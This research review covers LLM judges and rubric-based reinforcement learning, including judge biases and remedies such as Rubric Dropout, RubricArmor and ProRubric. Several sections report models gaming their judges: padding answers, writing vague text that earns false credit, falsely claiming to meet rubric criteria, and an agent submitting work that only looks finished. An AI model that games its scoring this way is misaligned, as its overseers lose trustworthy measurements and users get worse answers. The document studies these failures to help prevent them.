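A rubric can name every quality that matters and still not determine which answer is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone asking how to get to campus. Answer A offers two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way, in no more than 12 words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer meets two. If A's criteria are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. A judge that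 must pick a winner without given weights has to supply its own.

To see how often judges trade criteria off without saying so, Pan and colleagues wrote simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, with five yes/no criteria that a program could verify. GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 pairs in which each answer was better on at least one criterion, and saw each pair in both orders. With no rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner in 44% of the 400 presentations, and in 30% it did so without stating how it had traded the criteria off. When told to leave such pairs undecided, it never picked a winner. The output format also changed, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

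Six smaller models broke the rule even when they were given the correct verdict on every criterion and only had to combine the verdicts. With reasoning switched off, they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both orders, it chose the one that had won on more criteria, although the instructions explicitly banned majority voting. In effect, the models were adding up an unweighted checklist. Scoring the chest-pain station this way would favour candidate A, who asked twelve more questions than B and lost only on the diagnosis.

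Turning reasoning on nearly eliminated these violations in the three models tested, but a model can still apply the rule for combining verdicts to verdicts that are wrong. Pan and colleagues also used real chatbot answers from the MultiPref collection, where four people had agreed on which answer was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 presentations that should have been left undecided under the rule. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but those scores differed from the people's.

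People's scores aren't interchangeable either. When Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to each person's own scores for the three qualities, the result contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the other three people's average scores instead, the result contradicted it in 28.8%. A halo effect may explain part of this difference, because it would make people's own scores match their overall preference unusually well.

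### Judges that agree with one another

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting such criteria helps, using five judges from three companies. A model rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from .58 to .65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judges' agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change.

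On HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The HealthBench result is weak evidence because the model rewrote only five of 34 criteria.

When a model rewrites a criterion without human scores, the new version may not match what the experts meant. "Explains the diagnosis clearly" could mean using plain words or giving the reasoning behind the diagnosis. If the new version is "uses no medical terms", the judges will probably agree more often. But if the experts cared about the reasoning, the judges will now be scoring vocabulary instead. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide how to rewrite them.

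Negative wording led an AI judge to contradict its own explanation. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer doesn't ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a test answer failed because it asked such questions, then marked the criterion as met. A second judge gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Developers can look for such mistakes by testing each criterion on an answer that obviously fails it.

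### Reliability figures that describe the answers

Reliability coefficients from educational testing can also mislead developers about an LLM judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every item. Across the 180 answers with usable verdicts, inter-item reliability was .522 for Haiku's verdicts and .523 for the correct ones, so a developer who rejected Haiku as unreliable on the basis of this coefficient would also reject a perfect judge.

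Zhu used KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no items. It is 0 when the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances. Suppose each of ten items has an independent 50% chance of appearing in an answer. Each item has a variance of 0.25, so the item variances add to 2.5. Because the items are independent, the total score also has a variance of 2.5, and KR-20 is 0 even if the judge never makes a mistake. In simulations with Haiku's measured error rate of 4.7%, Zhu raised KR-20 from .01 to .68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

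As a judge, Haiku accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. An answer with five of the ten items would therefore gain about half a point on average, and some of these answers would reach a pass mark of six. Five of the 130 checklist items caused 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those.

### What a holistic verdict lets through

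A judge asked only for an overall verdict may not check whether anything is missing. In the security experiment by Asgari and colleagues, 12 reports left out one of the two weaknesses the researchers had planted in each system. Asked to pass or fail each report, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 12, Haiku 5.5 passed ten and Opus 5.5 passed nine. The judges had the inventory and could have found the omissions, but their instructions did not mention completeness.

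When Sonnet judged reports on six hand-written checks separately, it caught every flawed report and passed 96% of the correct ones. It did just as well when it read the same checks as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict. The improvement therefore came from telling Sonnet what to look for, and judging each check separately added nothing.

Checklists written by a model had the opposite fault. They caught nearly every flawed report but passed only 2% to 8% of the correct ones, mostly because they included requirements that weren't in the task, such as advice on fixing each weakness. A developer who looks only at accuracy could miss this. One of these checklists passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones, which makes it 89% accurate on a test set where 90% of the reports are flawed. Three rounds of review by a model didn't raise its pass rate for correct reports, but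 one revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised it to more than 80%.

Strict itemized grading did worse than a holistic verdict on another set of answers, which had to stay faithful to supplied documents. When an answer had to pass ten separate general checks, the judge accepted 41% of the answers that people considered faithful. When the judge read the same checks as a paragraph, it accepted 75%. One check ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supports, but answering a question from several passages usually takes a little inference. Requiring every check to pass means rejecting an answer for this, even though a judge that weighs everything together can excuse it. With no checks, the judge accepted 81% of the faithful answers but caught fewer of the unfaithful ones, 88% compared with 95% for the ten separate checks.

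Overall scores also depend on how freely a judge gives top marks, as they do with lenient and severe examiners. When the security reports needed 5 out of 5 to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct ones, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%. The pass mark matters as much as the judge, since Sonnet passed 96% of the reports that omitted a weakness at a pass mark of 3, 58% at 4 and none at 5. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which LLM judges avoided the ends of the scale. This is a particular problem in clinical screening, where errors at the extremes have the worst consequences. Opus's many top marks show that not every judge avoids the ends of the scale on every task.

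### Length, formatting and a judge's own answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five AI judges on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. Some pairs differed only in formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The bias, measured as the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one, was .76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, .72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, .68 for Claude Sonnet 4, .40 for Llama 3.3 70B and .10 for GPT-4o. Some preference may be reasonable because formatting can make an answer easier to read, but on 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

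The judges differed more on length. Llama and both Gemini models tended to prefer a padded answer nearly three times as long as the original, with biases of .24 to .44. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer, though with 50 pairs this could be chance. All five usually recognised that the longer answer was better when the shorter one had been cut off. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and biases can fade. Soumik found that answer order, a well-known problem with earlier judges, hardly mattered. A preference for padding is still worth testing for, since it can make a model's answers longer during training.

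Many judges also prefer answers from their own model. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did, and all eight models showed this bias. Better writing can't explain the gap, because the models were ranking the same answers.

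The real shift is slightly smaller than 1.22 positions, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down, which makes rankings from other judges look harsher. Eight ranks always average 4.5, so a difference of 1.22 means judges ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average and the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so the bias doesn't depend on seeing the model's name. It may arise because a judge overlooks the same mistakes it makes when answering. If a model has learned a wrong dose, it will probably give that dose when it answers a question and accept it when it grades the answer.

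The bias appeared whether or not the judges received five qualities to score, and Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work that found it even with yes/no criteria. It was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. On a panel of four, only one judge would share a family with any given answer.

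### Work that only looks finished

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or drawing a floor plan, well enough that a paying client would accept them. People judge the results, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to use an AI judge instead. The judge opened the agent's work and a professional's work in the relevant software and decided whether the client would accept the agent's version. Its developers had set its threshold on four earlier models so that it accepted about the same share of their projects as people had (3.3%).

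The threshold didn't carry over to newer models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.33%. Even if the AI judge accepted every project that people accepted, people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed and 56% of the Opus 4.8 ones. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of .90), so it could help track relative progress but not estimate how much of the work AI can do.

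One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why newer models are harder to judge. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and the Center for AI Safety thinks today's agents still can't use such software well enough to do that reliably. Itemized grading wouldn't solve the problem by itself. The submission would meet a criterion such as "includes a realistic picture of the bathroom", and a judge could verify "the picture matches the 3D model" only by opening the file.

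## How does a model trained against a checklist exploit it?

A model trained against a checklist learns to write whatever earns marks. Some of this is better content, but the rest is text that the judge credits by mistake or padding that satisfies the items while making the answer worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when the training score rises while the answers move away from what the score was meant to measure.

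### The training loop

The experiments below all use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, usually 8 or 16.
2. An LLM judge marks each rubric item as met or not met, for every answer.
3. A formula, usually the weighted sum, turns the marks into one reward per answer.
4. The training program compares the answers: advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
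5. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

During this training, the model sees the question but not the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, point out that the reward covers the whole answer and doesn't identify which parts earned it. A useless sentence in a high-scoring answer is therefore reinforced as strongly as a useful one.

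Suppose four answers to a question about chest pain deserve rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so training favours the best answer and leaves the middle two alone. If the judge wrongly credits one of the middle answers with a checklist item worth 0.2, the advantages become −1.51, −0.30, +0.90 and +0.90. Training then encourages the wrongly credited answer as much as the best one and makes the other middle answer less likely, even though the two middle answers are equally good.

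One mistake like this does little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that the model can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse, because each wrong credit makes the next one more likely.

### Errors of the judge and gaps in the rubric

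In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways this training can go wrong. The judge may credit items that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. They had stronger judges mark the same answers with the same rubrics to find the first judge's errors, then had those stronger judges compare answers with and without the rubric to find gaps in the rubric.

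They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. Before training, the weak judge gave credit that most of the panel rejected in 10% of its verdicts in medicine and 20% in science. The strong judge did so in about 5% of its verdicts in both subjects.

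The *exploitation rate* measures how much of what the model has just learned is false credit. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the items that the training judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. Then

exploitation rate = weight of the newly credited items that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited items.

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted items and all the panel members reject the same four, the rate is 40%. The measure probably understates the problem, because an item isn't counted as rejected if even one panel member credits it.

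| Subject | Weak judge, first check to last | Strong judge, range during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting values are high because a judge's new credits tend to be borderline cases, where it makes most of its mistakes, so they don't show hacking by themselves. The evidence for hacking is that the values rose under the weak judge but not under the strong one. Larger models had the same problem. In medicine, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

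Training with the weak judge still improved the medical model. Its score from the panel rose from .25 to .38 before slipping to .36. On HealthBench, it rose from .214 to .293 by step 200 and then fell to .277, while the model trained with the strong judge reached .319 and stayed close to that. The declines didn't show in the weak judge's own score, which was still at or near its highest when training ended.

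The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, the panel members and the strong judge all had a macro-F1 of about .80, while the weak judge had .76 in medicine and about .75 in science. A developer who compared the two training judges only on that test might well have chosen the weak one because it was cheaper.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report results that often support that choice. They trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of judges. One judge, Gemma 4 26B, cut grading costs by about 99% compared with the reference judges, and models trained with it averaged only one point below the best available. A judge's agreement with the reference judges didn't reliably predict how well it would work for training, though a very weak judge left the smallest model worse than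 before training.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A cheap judge can be accurate, but its overall agreement figure doesn't show whether a model can learn to trigger its remaining errors. Plesner and colleagues also scored their trained models only with rubrics, so their results can't show whether the answers got worse in ways the rubrics don't measure.

### Three kinds of wrongly credited item

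Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly awarded credits from the four runs and had language models describe and sort them. Three kinds were about equally common. The examples here are invented and involve a patient who writes to a chatbot about sudden, tearing chest pain.

| Kind of error | Share | Rubric item | Text that wrongly gets credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of a compound item | 36.0% | Says that the aorta may be torn and warns against clot-dissolving drugs | "This could be a tear in the aorta." |
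| Content inferred but never stated | 34.6% | Tells the patient to call an ambulance | "Symptoms like these can be very serious." |
| Loose match of topic | 29.4% | Explains that pain tearing through to the back suggests a torn aorta | "Chest pain can come from the heart or the large blood vessels." |

The first kind occurred even though the judge was told to credit an item only if the answer met every part of it. Splitting compound items would remove some of these errors but wouldn't help with the other two kinds. Some OSCE examiners likewise gave good students credit for things they hadn't seen them do.

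The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The model produced more and more of the vague, nearly right text that both judges tend to over-credit, and apparently didn't discover a special trick for fooling GPT-4o-mini.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A perfect judge wouldn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the original, untrained model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three judges compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

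| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics largely explain this. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% rewards it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of safety disclaimers that the model supplied rose from 26% to 60%, while it met slightly fewer of the items that forbid something. Adding a line about seeing a doctor easily gains a mark and risks losing almost none under these rubrics.

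However, the instructions for judging without the rubrics weren't neutral. They told the judges to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. The scale for correctness also depended on the number of errors, so a longer answer would lose marks even if the same proportion of its claims were true. That may be roughly what happened. As answers to a question met more of the rubric, the share of their claims that were false hardly changed (r = −.03), but the number of false claims rose (r = .18), so a patient who read the whole answer would still see more of them.

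No human experts compared these answers, so we don't know how strongly a doctor would prefer the original. But the pattern was the same for all three judges and appeared in all four training runs. Judging errors made the decline worse. With the weak judge, overall quality fell more than twice as far in medicine and about five times as far in science.

On HealthBench questions, the same medical model lost only about a quarter of a point in overall quality. HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults, but this doesn't explain the smaller loss because the model only answered HealthBench's questions and never trained on its rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar decline in medical answers to the weighted sum itself.

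### How this differs from students and checklists

The pattern resembles the 2002 OSCE experiment, in which students who expected checklists scored higher on the checklists and lower on the global ratings. In both cases, performance improved on the measure that counted but worsened when judged on overall quality.

A model is under far more pressure than a student to exploit a checklist. In the medical runs, the model answered each of 12,519 questions 16 times in each of five passes, producing about a million graded answers. The rubrics averaged about 26 items, so the judge gave some 26 million verdicts. A student at ten stations with twenty items each gets 200, and usually doesn't learn which items they got wrong. Students also have reasons to behave well besides marks, such as concern for the patient, whereas the training loop rewards only the score, apart from a small penalty for drifting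 too far from the original model.

The other difference is that the students who asked questions to fill "OSCE boxes" did so deliberately and could explain it afterwards. A model can exploit a checklist without intending to, because training reinforces whatever happened to accompany a high reward. To study this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge. In each run, the judge gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model came to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It did so sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. Six runs are few, but this is what one would expect if a useless habit first spreads by appearing alongside useful ones.

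Some of these exploits look very much like lying. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues describe a model that answered a physics question by claiming that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. By training step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the model's answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore unsupported claims, the model's average score fell from .830 to .404.

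This model had first learned to imitate answers from a larger model, which had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise its score. Some of those answers probably contained claims of this kind, which the judge then rewarded, so they became more common during training. When the researchers replaced the imitation stage with one in which the model wrote its own answers and the larger model guided it word by word, only 1.7% of its final answers contained such claims. None of these experiments tested for an intention to deceive, and the results can all be explained without one.

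A medical school can keep its checklists secret so that students can't rehearse them, but secrecy doesn't stop a model from exploiting a rubric, because the model learns what the rubric rewards by trial and error, without ever seeing it. To prevent this, the developer has to change the rubric or how training uses it.

### Rubric Dropout

One way to make a rubric harder to exploit is to keep changing which items count. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the training program ignores a random 30–50% of each rubric's items at every step, always keeping at least three. It grades all the answers to a question in that step on the same items, so the comparison stays fair, and makes a new selection the next time the question comes up.

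An example shows why dropout might work. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points because of a single item worth four, and another leads by four points because of four items worth one each. If each item has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average two points, but the first is always either four or zero, while the second is usually between one and three. A trick that satisfies one valuable item therefore gives a noisier signal than a broadly better answer does. This makes the trick harder to learn, but doesn't change its average reward relative to the other answer. Yang and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition they haven't proved.

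They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives averages for the largest model over steps 400 to 600.

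| Measure | No dropout | 50% dropout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine (HealthBench-Hard), stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, items wrongly credited by GPT-4o-mini | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science (ResearchQA), stronger judge's score | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Science, items wrongly credited by GPT-4o-mini | 37.3% | 29.5% |

The largest gains at any model size were 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Dropping 60% of the items gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining items covered too little of what makes an answer good. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

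Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. The peaks were similar, and in medicine the peak without dropout, 31.2%, was higher than the dropout model's later average. A developer who knew when to stop training could get much of the benefit without dropout.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find that moment without a panel of expensive judges. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely it would be to write them without the rubric. While the model is learning real content, those answers become more likely. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

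Rubrics often contain redundant items, which weakens dropout. If three items cover the same requirement in different words and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups items with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It raised the score from the stronger judge by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the main comparisons.

### RubricArmor

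Dropout can't penalise a fault that no item mentions. The method in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for such gaps before training starts. One language model writes an answer intended to pass every item but fail the task. If the answer passes every item, another judge, which isn't given the rubric, assesses whether the fault is real and serious. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new items. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

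In the paper's simplest example, someone asks for the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revised rubric adds an item covering that error.

Across nine sets of comparisons, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items, so the gain came more from better items than from extra ones. Accuracy was only 71.69% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. Concrete examples also made the difference in the security-report experiment.

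The researchers then trained three small models with the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. It led on every measure that adjusts for length or formatting, which suggests that the models weren't just writing longer answers. It also had the highest average scores on HealthBench-Hard, whose rubrics weren't used in training, but it led the next-best method by only 0.6 to 1.5 points.

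The paper acknowledges that this is indirect evidence about reward hacking. It doesn't report an exploitation rate or track a training score against a stronger judge's score. Models trained with the simple one-attempt rubrics also improved on most of the tests, so there may have been little hacking to prevent. The same language model served as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so all four may overlook the same mistakes. *CARE* (2026) instead proposes revising the rubric during training as new faults appear, so the faults at least come from the model being trained rather than from another model's guesses about it.

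## Does combining the items differently stop the exploitation?

Combining the items differently reduces the damage but hasn't stopped it. In the main experiment, on medical questions, a reward that gave credit only when related items were met together recovered about a third of the appropriateness that the model's answers had lost in training. Having the judge give one score for the whole rubric recovered slightly more.

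### Why a weighted sum favours cheap items

In a weighted sum, each item contributes a fixed share of the reward. If an item has weight w out of a total of W, raising the chance that an answer meets it by 0.1 adds 0.1 × w/W to the expected reward, however hard the item is and whatever else the answer gets right. Suppose a patient writes to a chatbot about tearing chest pain, and the rubric gives equal weight to telling him to call an ambulance and to suggesting that he write down his symptoms. A small model may often fail to recognise the emergency, but it can add the suggestion to any answer. Equal improvements on the two items add the same reward, so the model will probably learn the easier one first.

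*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this incentive without training a model. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the weighted sum changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference (+0.3). Both effects are no larger than noise, since paraphrasing an answer also moved the score by about a point. On these averages, an answer could omit its key recommendation, name one more checklist item and still score about six points higher.

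### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with the weighted sum as the reward. They tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria that weren't used in training. *Rubric coverage*, the figure developers usually publish, is the score on criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on for common situations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

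In the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B training with tests along the way, most of the drop came early, with appropriateness falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The full text of one test message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One criterion requires a referral that isn't buried in text. The other requires the model either to find out what it needs to know about the baby or to give advice for the likely possibilities.

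DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores, and no doctors read these answers. On a large set of physicians' verdicts, the model agreed with the physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another (F1 of .62 against .65). But an overly harsh judge would have lowered both scores, so harshness can't explain why one rose while the other fell.

### Length, judge and data

Length probably doesn't explain most of the drop in appropriateness. When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely recovered, reaching 27.1. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may have contributed. The stronger evidence is that a model trained with grouped items, described below, scored nearly ten points higher on appropriateness even though its answers were longer than the shortened ones, at 9,800 characters against 6,800.

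The decline also appeared under GPT-5.6 Luna, a judge from another company, which gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the trained one 14.4. When both judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it decided consistently, and Luna in 94%. The score fell much less, by 8.2 points, under a judge related to the one used in training, which fits the earlier finding that a model learns to write what its own judge over-credits.

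To check the data, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate ready-made answers from the same collection, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its coverage was as good as any method's in the main comparison. So choosing answers by rubric score isn't harmful in itself. However, picking the best of six gives far less opportunity to exploit a rubric than 300 steps of training, in which the model can keep finding new ways to raise its score. Imitation also lowered the 8B version's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, by 12 points.

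Two other changes to the training did not solve the problem. Tripling the weight of critical items, while giving formatting and duplicate items no weight, left appropriateness at 25.3. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

### Groups of items that must hold together

The proposed remedy is ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 items of a rubric into two to five groups, roughly one for each phase of a consultation. An answer receives the combined weight of a group's items only if it meets all of them. Critical-error rules in medical examinations use the same idea.

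Grouping changes what each item is worth. Take a group of three items that carries a share s of the total weight, and assume that the answer meets them independently, with chances p₁, p₂ and p₃. The chance of meeting all three is p₁p₂p₃, so the group's expected reward is s × p₁p₂p₃. The rate at which this grows with p₁ is

marginal incentive for item 1 = s × p₂ × p₃.

Satisfying an item therefore raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group is already satisfied. In this example, the three items have equal weights and make up the whole rubric, so s = 1.

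| Item | Chance of meeting it now | Reward for raising that chance by 0.1, weighted sum | The same, grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Says that tearing pain can mean a torn aorta | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Says that chest pain can be serious | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.010 |

Under the sum, all three improvements add the same amount to the score, so the model does best to make the easiest one. Under grouping, the ambulance is worth four and a half times as much as the platitude. Within a group, the same increase in probability always adds most to the expected score when it goes to the item the model is least likely to meet. This is because the increase is multiplied by the other two items' probabilities, whose product is p₁p₂p₃ divided by the item's own probability. The calculation treats the items as independent, which is a simplification,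 since an answer that mentions a torn aorta is more likely to mention an ambulance too.

Grouping can also leave a model with too little to learn from. If the chance of meeting each item is 0.1, raising that chance to 0.2 for one item adds 0.001 to the expected reward, compared with 0.033 under the sum. Large groups make this worse. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from in those sets.

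The table gives the results for the 4B model. Each trained model's scores are averages over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same items, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

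Grouping the items without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points (about a third). The lowest of the three grouped runs (31.9) scored above the highest weighted-sum run (28.4), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Removing most of these clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points.

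The improvement doesn't seem to come from strictness, since a version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, about the same as ProRubric. In all the better-scoring versions, no item earned credit by itself. It also isn't certain that the strict rule was applied, because the judge reads a whole group and returns one verdict, rather than giving separate verdicts for a program to combine. Pan and colleagues found that models often break rules for combining items.

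### Where the remedy stops

ProRubric stayed 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, as did the 8B version (45.8 against 62.5). When judging without a rubric, Luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of the pairs it decided, while DeepSeek preferred ProRubric in 67%. The researchers describe the result as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers leave out much of what patients need. A moderate penalty for drifting from the original model improved the balance, giving ProRubric scores of 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

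The main reason for the shortfall is that the groups themselves are still added up. One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 items became four groups:

- recognising the emergency (weight 59)
- listing possible causes (118)
- describing the tests to expect (36)
- communicating clearly (20)

The total is 233, so an answer that fails the emergency group entirely can still earn 75% of the reward. Adding material to complete another group still raises the reward, which helps explain why ProRubric's answers remained three times as long as the untrained model's.

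### One score for the whole rubric

Implicit aggregation, the single overall score in the table, did as well as ProRubric without any regrouping or rewriting. At 8B it scored slightly higher on appropriateness, 47.6 against 45.8.

Gunjal and colleagues had already compared explicit and implicit aggregation in training. The explicit version weighted each item by its label: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Meeting four optional items therefore more than makes up for missing an essential one. In the implicit version, the judge saw the same labels and rated the whole answer from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall, and the researchers called fixed weighted sums potentially "brittle". However, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the grader on HealthBench, so the scores may include credit that this judge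 gives by mistake.

Developers of another medical model repeated the comparison in late 2026 and got the opposite result until they adjusted for length. The table gives their scores after 200 training steps.

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

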